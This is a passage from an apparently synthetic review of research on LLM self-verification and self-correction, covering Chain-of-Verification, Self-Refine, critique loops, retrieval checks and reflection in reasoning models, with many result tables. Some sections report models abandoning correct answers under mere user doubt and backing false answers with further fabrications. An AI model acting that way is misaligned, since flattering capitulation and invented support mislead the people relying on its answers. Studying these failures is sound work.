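| Wikidata, wrong names per answer | 2.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.79 | – |
| Wiki-Category, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| MultiSpanQA, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies, FACTSCORE | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |
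| Biographies, facts per text | 16.6 | 12.8 | – | 11.7 | 12.3 |

On Wikidata questions, the two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the correct ones. The paper calls the loss of correct names relatively small. The remaining answers averaged about one name each, and almost two-thirds of those names were wrong.

The biographies lost less of their supported content. Multiplying the score by the number of facts gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts in an average draft. Factor+revise left about 8.8 supported and 3.5 unsupported. On MultiSpanQA, the factored version raised both precision, from 0.40 to 0.50, and recall, from 0.38 to 0.46, so saying less can't explain the improvement.

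Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested whether shortening biographies is enough to raise their score. They cut the biographies of another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, and its score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. But cutting a text at a fixed length removes whatever comes last, while a check removes the facts that look doubtful. A closer baseline would be a prompt telling the model to leave out anything it was unsure of, which the paper doesn't include.

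The smaller differences are uncertain. The two list tasks have fewer than 60 questions each, and the paper reports a precision of 0.21 for the two-step version on Wiki-Category, although its counts of right and wrong names would give 0.49. FACTSCORE is also a rough measure. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared it with human judgments of 786 facts from biographies and found that the two agreed on 70%. They disagreed on the rest mainly because Wikipedia doesn't cover everything. The 15.5-point gain from draft to factor+revise is more convincing than the 2.9-point difference between joint and factored.

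### Short questions and open questions

About 17% of the names in the Wikidata drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the single-fact questions about those names correctly. The method works mainly because of this gap. The model often listed a person under the wrong city but gave the right birthplace when asked about it directly.

However, the two percentages measure different tasks. A checker that rejected every name would have judged 83% of them correctly, so answering 70% of the questions correctly doesn't by itself make a good filter. The counts of surviving names are more informative. Assuming that the rewrite added no new names, the joint version kept 69% of the right names and 33% of the wrong ones. The two-step version, which hides the draft, kept 64% of the right names and 23% of the wrong ones.

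Hiding the draft lowered false acceptances by about ten percentage points and raised false rejections by about five. Precision improved because most names in the drafts were wrong. With drafts that contained fewer wrong names, the same change could remove more correct names than wrong ones.

The wording of the checking questions also affects precision. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is an open question, while "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" is a yes-or-no question. On Wiki-Category, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions, 0.19 with yes-or-no questions, and 0.16 with a fixed template for checking whether each item answers the original request.

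A yes-or-no question puts the draft's claim back into the prompt, and the model tends to agree with it. ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957 as the birth date of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, but when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. In the joint version, where the prompt contains the whole draft anyway, yes-or-no and open questions gave the same precision, 0.15.

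### Where the draft still has influence

These results support the worry that a draft biases its own check, and hiding the draft is a partial remedy. The bias isn't total, since the joint version raised precision on Wikidata by 0.12 even though the model could see the draft. Hiding the draft added at most another 0.07.

Two of the four steps still depend on the draft. The model plans its verification questions from the draft, so those questions may not cover an assumption the draft leaves unstated. Suppose a user asks for "New York politicians", meaning people who hold office there, and the model lists politicians born in New York. The planned questions would probably be about birthplaces, so every name could pass even if some of those politicians hold office elsewhere.

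The factored version would also have trouble with the pump question from the first section. Even if the model planned to ask "How much water does the pump remove in the third hour?", it would have to answer without seeing the draft or the user's question, so it would lack the information it needs. Hiding both suits facts that the model may have learned in training, such as birthplaces, but not facts that only the user has supplied. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that they tested only directly stated factual errors, not mistakes in reasoning. Later experiments vary what the checker can see on other kinds of task.

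The rewrite is the other step that depends on the draft. The factored and factor+revise versions answer the checking questions in the same way, so the 7.7 points between them on biographies must come from later steps. The factored version apparently found many contradictions that its rewrite failed to remove. This fits a more recent finding in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) that reasoning containing made-up facts led to a correct answer 26.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% for reasoning without them, although harder questions may account for some of that difference.

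### Re-tests on newer models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, tested factor+revise on Llama 3.1 models with four sets of requests for long factual answers. They told the models to give as many specific details as possible and scored the answers with VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims and compares each with web search results. Its F1 score combines the share of claims that the search results support with the number of supported claims relative to a target, which ranged from 31 to 55 depending on the set.

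| Llama 3.1 70B, VeriScore F1 | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification with retrieved documents | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| Documents retrieved before writing | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Checking during writing | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

Without documents, Chain-of-Verification lowered the score on three of the four sets. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the score on all four, by 4 to 19 points. Chen and colleagues explain that the checked answers had high precision but were often shorter, so they lost recall. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the 70B model's checked answers to its unchecked ones in only 31% to 39% of comparisons.

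The two studies agree about precision. The 2023 biographies contained only about 12 facts after checking, and FACTSCORE doesn't penalise omissions. Whether the method helps depends on how much a user values a complete answer.

Scores like these also need some caution. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that FACTSCORE and VeriScore give credit for supported claims even when they are irrelevant to the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. Changing the judge or the source of evidence affected the scores more than any of the five training methods they compared. They did not test Chain-of-Verification, but their findings make a half-point change in the table difficult to interpret, though the 19-point fall is harder to dismiss.

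Short-answer tests give mixed results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* averaged results from several models on about 100 questions from each dataset. Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one article, but lowered it from 80.0% to 78.5% on CommonsenseQA. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without a check gave 83.3% on HotpotQA. The paper also reports that Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 18.6% to 37.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Because the starting figure is lower than that, some of the gain may have come from repairing unusable answers.

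*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea behind the method, that models answer separate single-fact questions more accurately. Nine models were given 1,433 questions that each need several facts. In one condition, the model answered the whole question directly. In another, it answered a hand-verified series of smaller questions, one per prompt, without seeing the original. The models had no draft to correct, so the experiment tested splitting up a question but not checking an answer.

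Answering one small question at a time usually made models of up to about 70 billion parameters more accurate. Qwen2.5 72B improved from 31.7% to 61.0% on one set. The advantage disappeared with stronger models, and GPT-5.1 became less accurate on five of the six sets, by 3.0 to 7.8 points. Its direct answers were already much better than those of the smaller models, so separate questions had less room to improve them.

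Disagreement between the two answers remained a useful warning, even for the strongest models. Madhwal and colleagues had the models say "I don't know" whenever the answers differed, and this detected errors better than standard uncertainty measures. The check is then used to withhold doubtful answers rather than correct them.

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do something similar. Each training example contains a first answer, a checking question, an answer to that question written without access to the first answer, and a second attempt at the original question. The model learns to abstain if the two attempts conflict. The training procedure skips passages that contain false answers so that the model doesn't learn the errors. In use, however, the trained model writes all the stages as one continuous text, so its first answer is in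 its context when it answers the checking question.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one version of this training cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7% of all questions, while its right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.3%. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, losing about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Its wrong answers fell from 14.8% to 10.1% and its right answers from 79.9% to 75.0%.

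### Checking against retrieved documents

An earlier method, RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), writes questions about a draft, searches outside the model for evidence on each one, and edits the draft where the evidence contradicts it. The worked examples in its prompts encourage small edits.

In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) compared RARR with Chain-of-Verification on 819 news summaries. The summaries came from a collection built by altering names and relations in the text. GPT-4o-mini answered the checking questions from memory, from search results or from the original article. A language model then scored the revised summaries for factuality out of 100.

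| Evidence for the checking questions | Chain-of-Verification | RARR |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 45 | 62 |
| Search snippets, three search engines | 42 to 50 | 49 to 60 |
| Passages from full web pages | – | 50 to 51 |
| The original article | 63 | 67 |

Both methods did best with the original article. Searching the web lowered RARR's factuality score with every search engine, but with snippets from Google or Bing, its overall quality score rose slightly and its summaries contradicted the reference less often. Passages from full web pages were often irrelevant, but the model still used them in the summary.

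Chain-of-Verification, which had no worked examples in this study, changed the summaries much more than RARR did. One original summary reported that a space telescope had captured a new image of a cluster of galaxies, which let astronomers see further into the distant universe. The altered version changed "new" to "old" and the astronomers to biologists. The revision, made after a Google search, removed both errors but no longer reported the new image. It explained at length what the telescope was designed for and said only that it could capture such images. When 25 people rated ten summaries revised by each method, RARR averaged 0.68 out of 1 and Chain-of-Verification 0.54.

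*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that retrieve documents, describes two related limits. A check can't correct a claim if the documents don't contain the truth, and a model required to cite something may cite a passage that doesn't support its claim.

A controlled collection of documents reduces the first problem. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer medical questions using treatment guidelines. Their system then split each answer into single facts, retrieved seven new passages for each fact and marked the fact true or false. It rewrote false facts up to three times, then rewrote the whole answer. Unlike factored Chain-of-Verification, the check also used the original question as evidence, so that it wouldn't reject details about a patient just because no guideline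 mentioned them. Medical experts judged the results.

| Questions | False facts caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (50, used to tune the prompts) | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board (40) | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

Improvements outnumbered losses on every set, and the real cases benefited most. But outside the questions used for tuning, the check missed about half of the false facts. Going from no worked examples to four made the check stricter. It caught 78% of false facts, up from 44%, but 61% of its rejections were justified, down from 95%. The result also depended on the model. On the prostate cancer questions, MedGemma 27B improved 30% of its answers and worsened 6%, while OpenBioLLM 70B improved 4% and worsened 10%.

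Checking and rewriting used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. On a separate benchmark scored by GPT-4o, the method raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 16.0 to 17.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 19.3 to 20.5. Asking the same models to criticise and improve their answers, without checking each fact, gave scores of 17.5 and 20.0, which were not significantly different.

These studies all retrieve documents after the draft is written. In the table from Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B scored 2.0 to 5.6 points higher when it was given documents before writing than when documents were used in a later check. Their own system scored higher still. It checks each new sentence, and deletes and rewrites any that contains a factual error before the model continues. It had some advantage in the scoring, because its checker used the same claim-extraction and verification models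 as VeriScore.

This is evidence that late checks can hurt answers to factual questions, but the harm comes from revising the draft. Starting a new answer with the retrieved documents would avoid it.

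## Self-critique on reasoning tasks, with and without outside feedback

Chain-of-Verification suits drafts that can be split into separate facts. In a word problem or a puzzle, each step builds on the ones before it, so researchers more often have the model criticise its whole solution and then rewrite it.

### The loop and the case for it

Two widely cited methods from 2023 have a model criticise its own work and try again. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, the model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it using the criticism, and it can repeat the last two steps. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, is for tasks that a model attempts several times. After a failure, such as a program that doesn't pass its tests, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and software adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. Reflexion therefore needs a signal that the attempt failed,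 while Self-Refine can run without outside feedback.

Both methods rely on the idea that judging an answer should be easier than producing one. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Most people need a while to find a solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8, but they can quickly check that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) equals 24.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that the argument that checking is easier than solving applies to language models. That argument compares how much work a correct procedure needs for each task. They argue that if a model instead does something closer to approximate retrieval from its training text, the difficulty of the task should matter little, and checking need not be easier than solving.

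### Stopping with and without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some early successes, including Reflexion's, depended on the answer key. Software compared each answer with the key and ended the loop as soon as the answer was right, so the model revised only wrong answers and could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

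They ran the self-critique loop with the answer key and then without it. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Revised, with the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
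| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The gain on CommonSenseQA shows how much the answer key contributes. Each question has five options, so a program that used the key only to detect wrong answers, and replaced them with random untried options up to twice, would fix half of them and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. With the key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%.

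Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it did change an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than the reverse. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell so much on CommonSenseQA because it has wrong options that sound relevant, and a model told to look for problems can easily switch to one of them. Milder wording reduced the loss. Told to "verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo ended half a point below its first-answer accuracy on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. None of the three wordings Huang and colleagues tried raised accuracy.

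One round of this procedure takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five. The same calls could instead produce separate answers for a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a related method, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question and then criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. The debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while a majority vote over the same numbers of responses scored 85.3% and 88.2%. They didn't run the same test on a model criticising itself, but a vote over only three answers scored 82.5%, well above the 74.7% that a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 reached after five calls of self-correction.

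A poor first prompt can also make revision look useful. Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine raised the score on CommonGen-Hard, where a text must include a long list of given concepts, from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the drafts scored 81.8%, and the same revision procedure lowered the score to 75.1%. In a survey of the wider literature, Kamoi and colleagues similarly argued that impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations had led researchers to overstate what self-correction can do.

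### Replacing the critic with a program

In the experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it and tried again for up to 15 rounds, with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt. In other runs, a program that never makes mistakes did the judging. They used 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- the Game of 24
- graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match
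- Blocksworld, which means planning the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another
- Mystery Blocksworld, the same task with the names of the objects and actions disguised

| Problems solved by GPT-4 (%) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only that the answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
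| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program picks from 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Program picks from 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Majority vote over 15 attempts | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique did worst on graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution. In a separate test of its judgment, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 wrong ones. Its verdicts were 72% accurate, compared with 76% for a checker that rejected everything. During self-critique, each false rejection discarded a correct colouring and made the model produce another, which was often worse. In Blocksworld, GPT-4's false rejection and false acceptance rates were both below a fifth, and self-critique raised its score by 15 points.

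The program's advantage came mostly from stopping once GPT-4 gave a correct answer. On three of the four tasks, asking the same question repeatedly and letting the program pick out a correct answer worked about as well as telling GPT-4 what was wrong. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism made very little difference. Their Blocksworld figures don't fit that conclusion, because GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the program named the first error, compared with 60% when the program reported only that the plan was wrong.

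CRITIC, a method by Gou and colleagues, uses tools of this kind in the critique. The model can run a search to check a fact or execute code to check a calculation, and it bases its criticism on the results. Stechly and colleagues credit CRITIC's developers with first noticing that self-critique can do worse than a sound verifier. In their own tests, when GPT-4 replaced the program that names the first error, the gain disappeared on three tasks and shrank by about two-thirds in Blocksworld. A search engine is less reliable than such a program because it can return irrelevant pages, as it did in the news-summary tests in the previous section.

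### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that fails to correct its answer may have missed the mistake, or noticed it and been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing mistakes separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically, and recorded where the first mistake occurred in each. People annotated four of the tasks by hand, and they agreed almost perfectly.

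GPT-4 did best of the five models tested. It correctly gave the mistake's exact location or reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases when it judged one step at a time, and in 39.8% when it judged the whole solution at once. Across the models, step-by-step checking also flagged more mistakes in solutions that had none, probably because each extra judgment is another chance to raise a false alarm. GPT-4 was checking another model's work, so the result doesn't show whether models have a "self-correction blind spot" for their own mistakes.

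Tyen and colleagues tested repair using the true location of the mistake. Software deleted the faulty step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue to a new answer. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and spoiled up to 11% of the right ones. With a random location, the same procedure corrected 5% to 22% and spoiled 7% to 16%.

This procedure restarts the model partway through its answer, with the mistake removed from the text it continues. The experiment therefore supports the view that models can recover once the bad step is gone, but it doesn't test whether they can revise a draft that still contains it. Even after the mistake was removed, PaLM 2 often wrote the same step again, so the software generated up to eight versions to find a different one.

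Knowing exactly where a mistake is doesn't guarantee a net gain in accuracy. On the task of tracking objects as people swap them, Tyen and colleagues calculate that their method would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but would lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

A model can also fix an error without recognising it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models about their own wrong answers to the harder GSM8K problems. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions incorrect, but it corrected 43 of them when told to check its work and fix any errors. It may have just solved those problems again. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and corrected 45. When the prompt included the model's own guess at where the error was, corrections fell to 19 for Claude and 26 for GPT-3.5. Li writes that these hints hurt all three models,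 but in the paper's results DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.

Li tested only wrong answers, so the figures don't count the right answers that the same prompts would have made wrong. A model that called every solution incorrect would have had a perfect detection score.

### Giving up right answers when challenged

Users often check an answer by asking the model whether it is sure. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, simulated this in 67,640 conversations with ten models. The model first chose an answer in a classification task, such as identifying a logical fallacy. The simulated user then questioned the answer without giving a counterargument. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

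The wording made a large difference. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. Claiming that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong lowered it about as much as the second wording.

All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so the changes weren't random. But accuracy fell because most first answers were right. GPT-4 started at 88.4% and changed 10.4% of its right answers, which lowered its accuracy by about nine points. It also changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, but only 11.6% of its first answers were wrong, so these changes could raise accuracy by at most 3.5 points.

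A user's doubt differs slightly from a model's own review of its answer, because the user's disagreement is some evidence that the answer is wrong. That evidence is weak, though, so a model with 88% accuracy should seldom change its answer. Laban and colleagues also trained one small model on artificial conversations in which a user expresses doubt, which reduced its loss of accuracy by 60%.

### Later tests of self-critique

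Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023, and their error rates don't apply to current models. Later studies show that the instructions given to the critic can determine the result.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, returned to Blocksworld with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Their prompt gave the critic the rules of the task and told it to look up the conditions each action in the plan requires, check that they held, and write down the state of the blocks afterwards. With up to ten rounds of criticism and no outside feedback, the share of correct plans rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority of five verdicts in each round raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached when a program checked the plans.

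They then removed parts of the instructions one after another, using a harder set of 1,000 problems.

| Instructions to the critic | Correct first plans (%) | Correct after ten rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the task and full procedure | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| Procedure without the rules | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| Only "verify each action" | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| Only a general request to verify the plan | 56.1 | 57.5 |

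A general request to check the plan barely helped, which fits the earlier failures. The same method raised GPT-4o's score from 42.8% to 64.2% on the easier set, but it didn't help Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, on Blocksworld.

These results show that self-critique can work without outside feedback when the model has an explicit rule to apply at every step, such as Blocksworld's conditions for lifting a block. A model checking for a hidden premise seldom has such a rule. The pump question, for example, doesn't state when it is valid to divide 600 by 100.

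Experiments by Stav and colleagues support this reading with newer models. Across their five models, self-correction removed two-thirds of errors on average on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to test, and never changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 97% to 100%. Gains were smaller on the varied tasks in BBEH, though they tended to be larger for tasks that two other language models had rated easier to verify. The study doesn't compare revision with using the same number of calls for extra attempts and a vote, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

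*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports mixed results from a much broader test, which covered 82 combinations of model and task from 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (reasoning about cause and effect).

Some of the gains were large. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, improved by 11.2 points on Corr2Cause, correcting 40.1% of its wrong answers and changing 3.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. A starting score of 17.4% is very low for that model, so the second pass may have made up for a poor first prompt, as in the Self-Refine case.

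Zhang also tried a small classifier that uses the first answer, including signs of the model's confidence, to decide whether to ask for a revision. On BoolQ, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier blocked the revisions, so the score stayed at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because he is missing some of the records needed to confirm that the test and training data were kept separate.

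### Locating errors thought by thought

In February 2026, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues tried to make mistakes easier to find by changing how the model writes its draft (*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*). Their method, Thought-ICS, prompts the model for one complete reasoning step at a time, so every step has a clear beginning and end. If the model judges its answer wrong, it names the first faulty step. Software then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from that point. The researchers tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and everyday reasoning.

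The method raised accuracy by 20 to 40 points when the answer key decided which answers needed correction. It cut the working early enough to remove the first mistake in about 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These shares are estimates, because three stronger models supplied the reference locations of the mistakes. Continuations from working with no mistake left were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as continuations from working that still contained one. This is consistent with the view that an early error keeps affecting later steps and that deleting it helps.

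Without the answer key, the model had to decide for itself when an answer was wrong, and the loop made 10.9% of right answers wrong while correcting 6.2% of wrong ones. By the formula in the first section, those rates lower accuracy whenever more than about 36% of the first answers are right. Requiring nine verdicts to agree before making a correction lowered the rates to 6.0% and 3.5%. The models also became worse at recognising a right answer as the loop went on.

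Samanta and colleagues found that most of the harm came when the model judged its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, or when it used up its allowed rounds without accepting an answer. When they had the software return the first draft in both situations, the method fixed more answers than it spoiled. It also did better than Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification on seven of the eight models. The first draft was also worth keeping as a fallback in the second section's comparison of revised and fresh answers.

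### Reflection inside a reasoning model's working

Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through their working, then keep checking it or try another approach. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 samples of this working from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every answer in each sample, and compared each answer with the next.

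More than 90% of these reflections left the answer as it was, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. A good check should leave right answers unchanged, so the effect on accuracy is more informative than the first figure. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That gain is small for the tokens used, but Huang and colleagues measured losses.

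Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on worked solutions with different amounts of reflection. Training on more reflection raised the accuracy of the first answer by 3.75 points on average, but raised the gain from later reflection, which could correct a wrong first answer, by only 0.3 points.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which the final answer is usually wrong when the first reasoning step is wrong. Difficult questions would produce both errors, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the first error caused the second.

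Models do correct themselves while still working towards an answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 pieces of working from five models. Each piece contained about 19 checks on a recent step and about six on a finished answer. When a model explicitly corrected a recent step, the new version was more likely to be sound, and the model was more likely to use it in reaching a right answer. This favours checking early, but the mistakes a model notices at once may also be the easiest to fix, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

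In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, at different points in its working, that there was an error in roughly the first fifth of that working. When told during its first solution, the model made a real correction 67.1% of the time. When told during later solutions, it did so less than 5% of the time. It refused to correct the error in 31.1% of these later cases, and in another 64.2% it changed the wording but continued with the same faulty logic.

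Without outside feedback, models seldom recovered from a wrong first solution. Counts from Jiang and colleagues for five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science imply that later solutions corrected only 1% to 8% of wrong first ones. Solutions also changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, which seems to conflict with the small gains that Kang and colleagues found. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues scored the final answer, and a model can try a bad alternative and still return its first result.

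The experiment with Qwen3-8B is some of the most direct evidence that a correction can come too late, although it covers only one small model. The error stayed in the model's context throughout, so the result applies to revising an answer, not to starting over. Jiang and colleagues also found that replacing an early mistake with a correct step made new errors appear more slowly, even after the mistake had led to others. When only the later errors were corrected, the original mistake kept causing new ones.

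## Experiments that change what the checker sees

In the last experiment of the previous section, a small reasoning model rarely corrected an early error that stayed in its context. The earlier text may have caused the model to repeat the mistake, or the model may have been unable to solve the problem. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping a claim the same and changing the text around it.

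### The false claim on its own

Zhang and colleagues studied hallucination snowballing, in which a model supports a wrong answer with further false claims. In a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

The researchers asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT three sets of 500 questions about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly and ChatGPT 39.9%. In one answer, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked separately about Hale's education, GPT-4 said he went to Bowdoin.

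For the flight questions, the new conversation included the full list of flights, so the model had the same evidence as before and only its own earlier answer was missing.

However, the separate questions were also easier. Checking whether 10733 is divisible by 3 takes much less work than checking whether it is prime. Every number in that set was prime, so "no" was the right answer to nearly every question about a factor, and a model biased towards "no" would have scored well. A stricter test would keep the claim word for word and change only who appears to have written it.

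### The same error in the model's turn and in the user's

Chat software marks each turn in a conversation as the user's or the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses these markers to present identical planted errors in two ways. In one condition, the error is in the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. In the other, it is in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. The simplest example is the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the answer 3. The model ends its turn without comment when the 3 is in its own turn, but corrects the sum when the 3 comes from the user.

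The errors came from three sources. One was a set of 286 trivial questions about small numbers and the alphabet. Another was 1,313 GSM8K problems, for which GPT-4.1 wrote worked solutions containing a mistake. The last was 448 problems from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions in which a language model had made genuine mistakes. Tsui tested 14 open models, none of them reasoning models, and defined the self-correction blind spot as

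blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. A blind spot of 0 means the error's placement makes no difference to accuracy, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average blind spot was 64.5%.

| Average accuracy over 14 models (%) | Trivial questions | GSM8K | PRM800K |
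|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Error in the model's turn, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| Error in the model's turn, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. On the trivial questions, adding "Wait" worked better than moving the error to the user's turn.

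Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers train models on after the first stage of learning from general text. Most of these examples are polished answers. In five widely used collections, the median example contained no words such as "wait", "but" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

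To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the collections of working written by reasoning models. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, although over 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics. On GSM8K, accuracy after an error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy after an error in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The fall also makes the blind spot smaller, because it is a ratio, but most of the change came from the improvement on the model's own turn.

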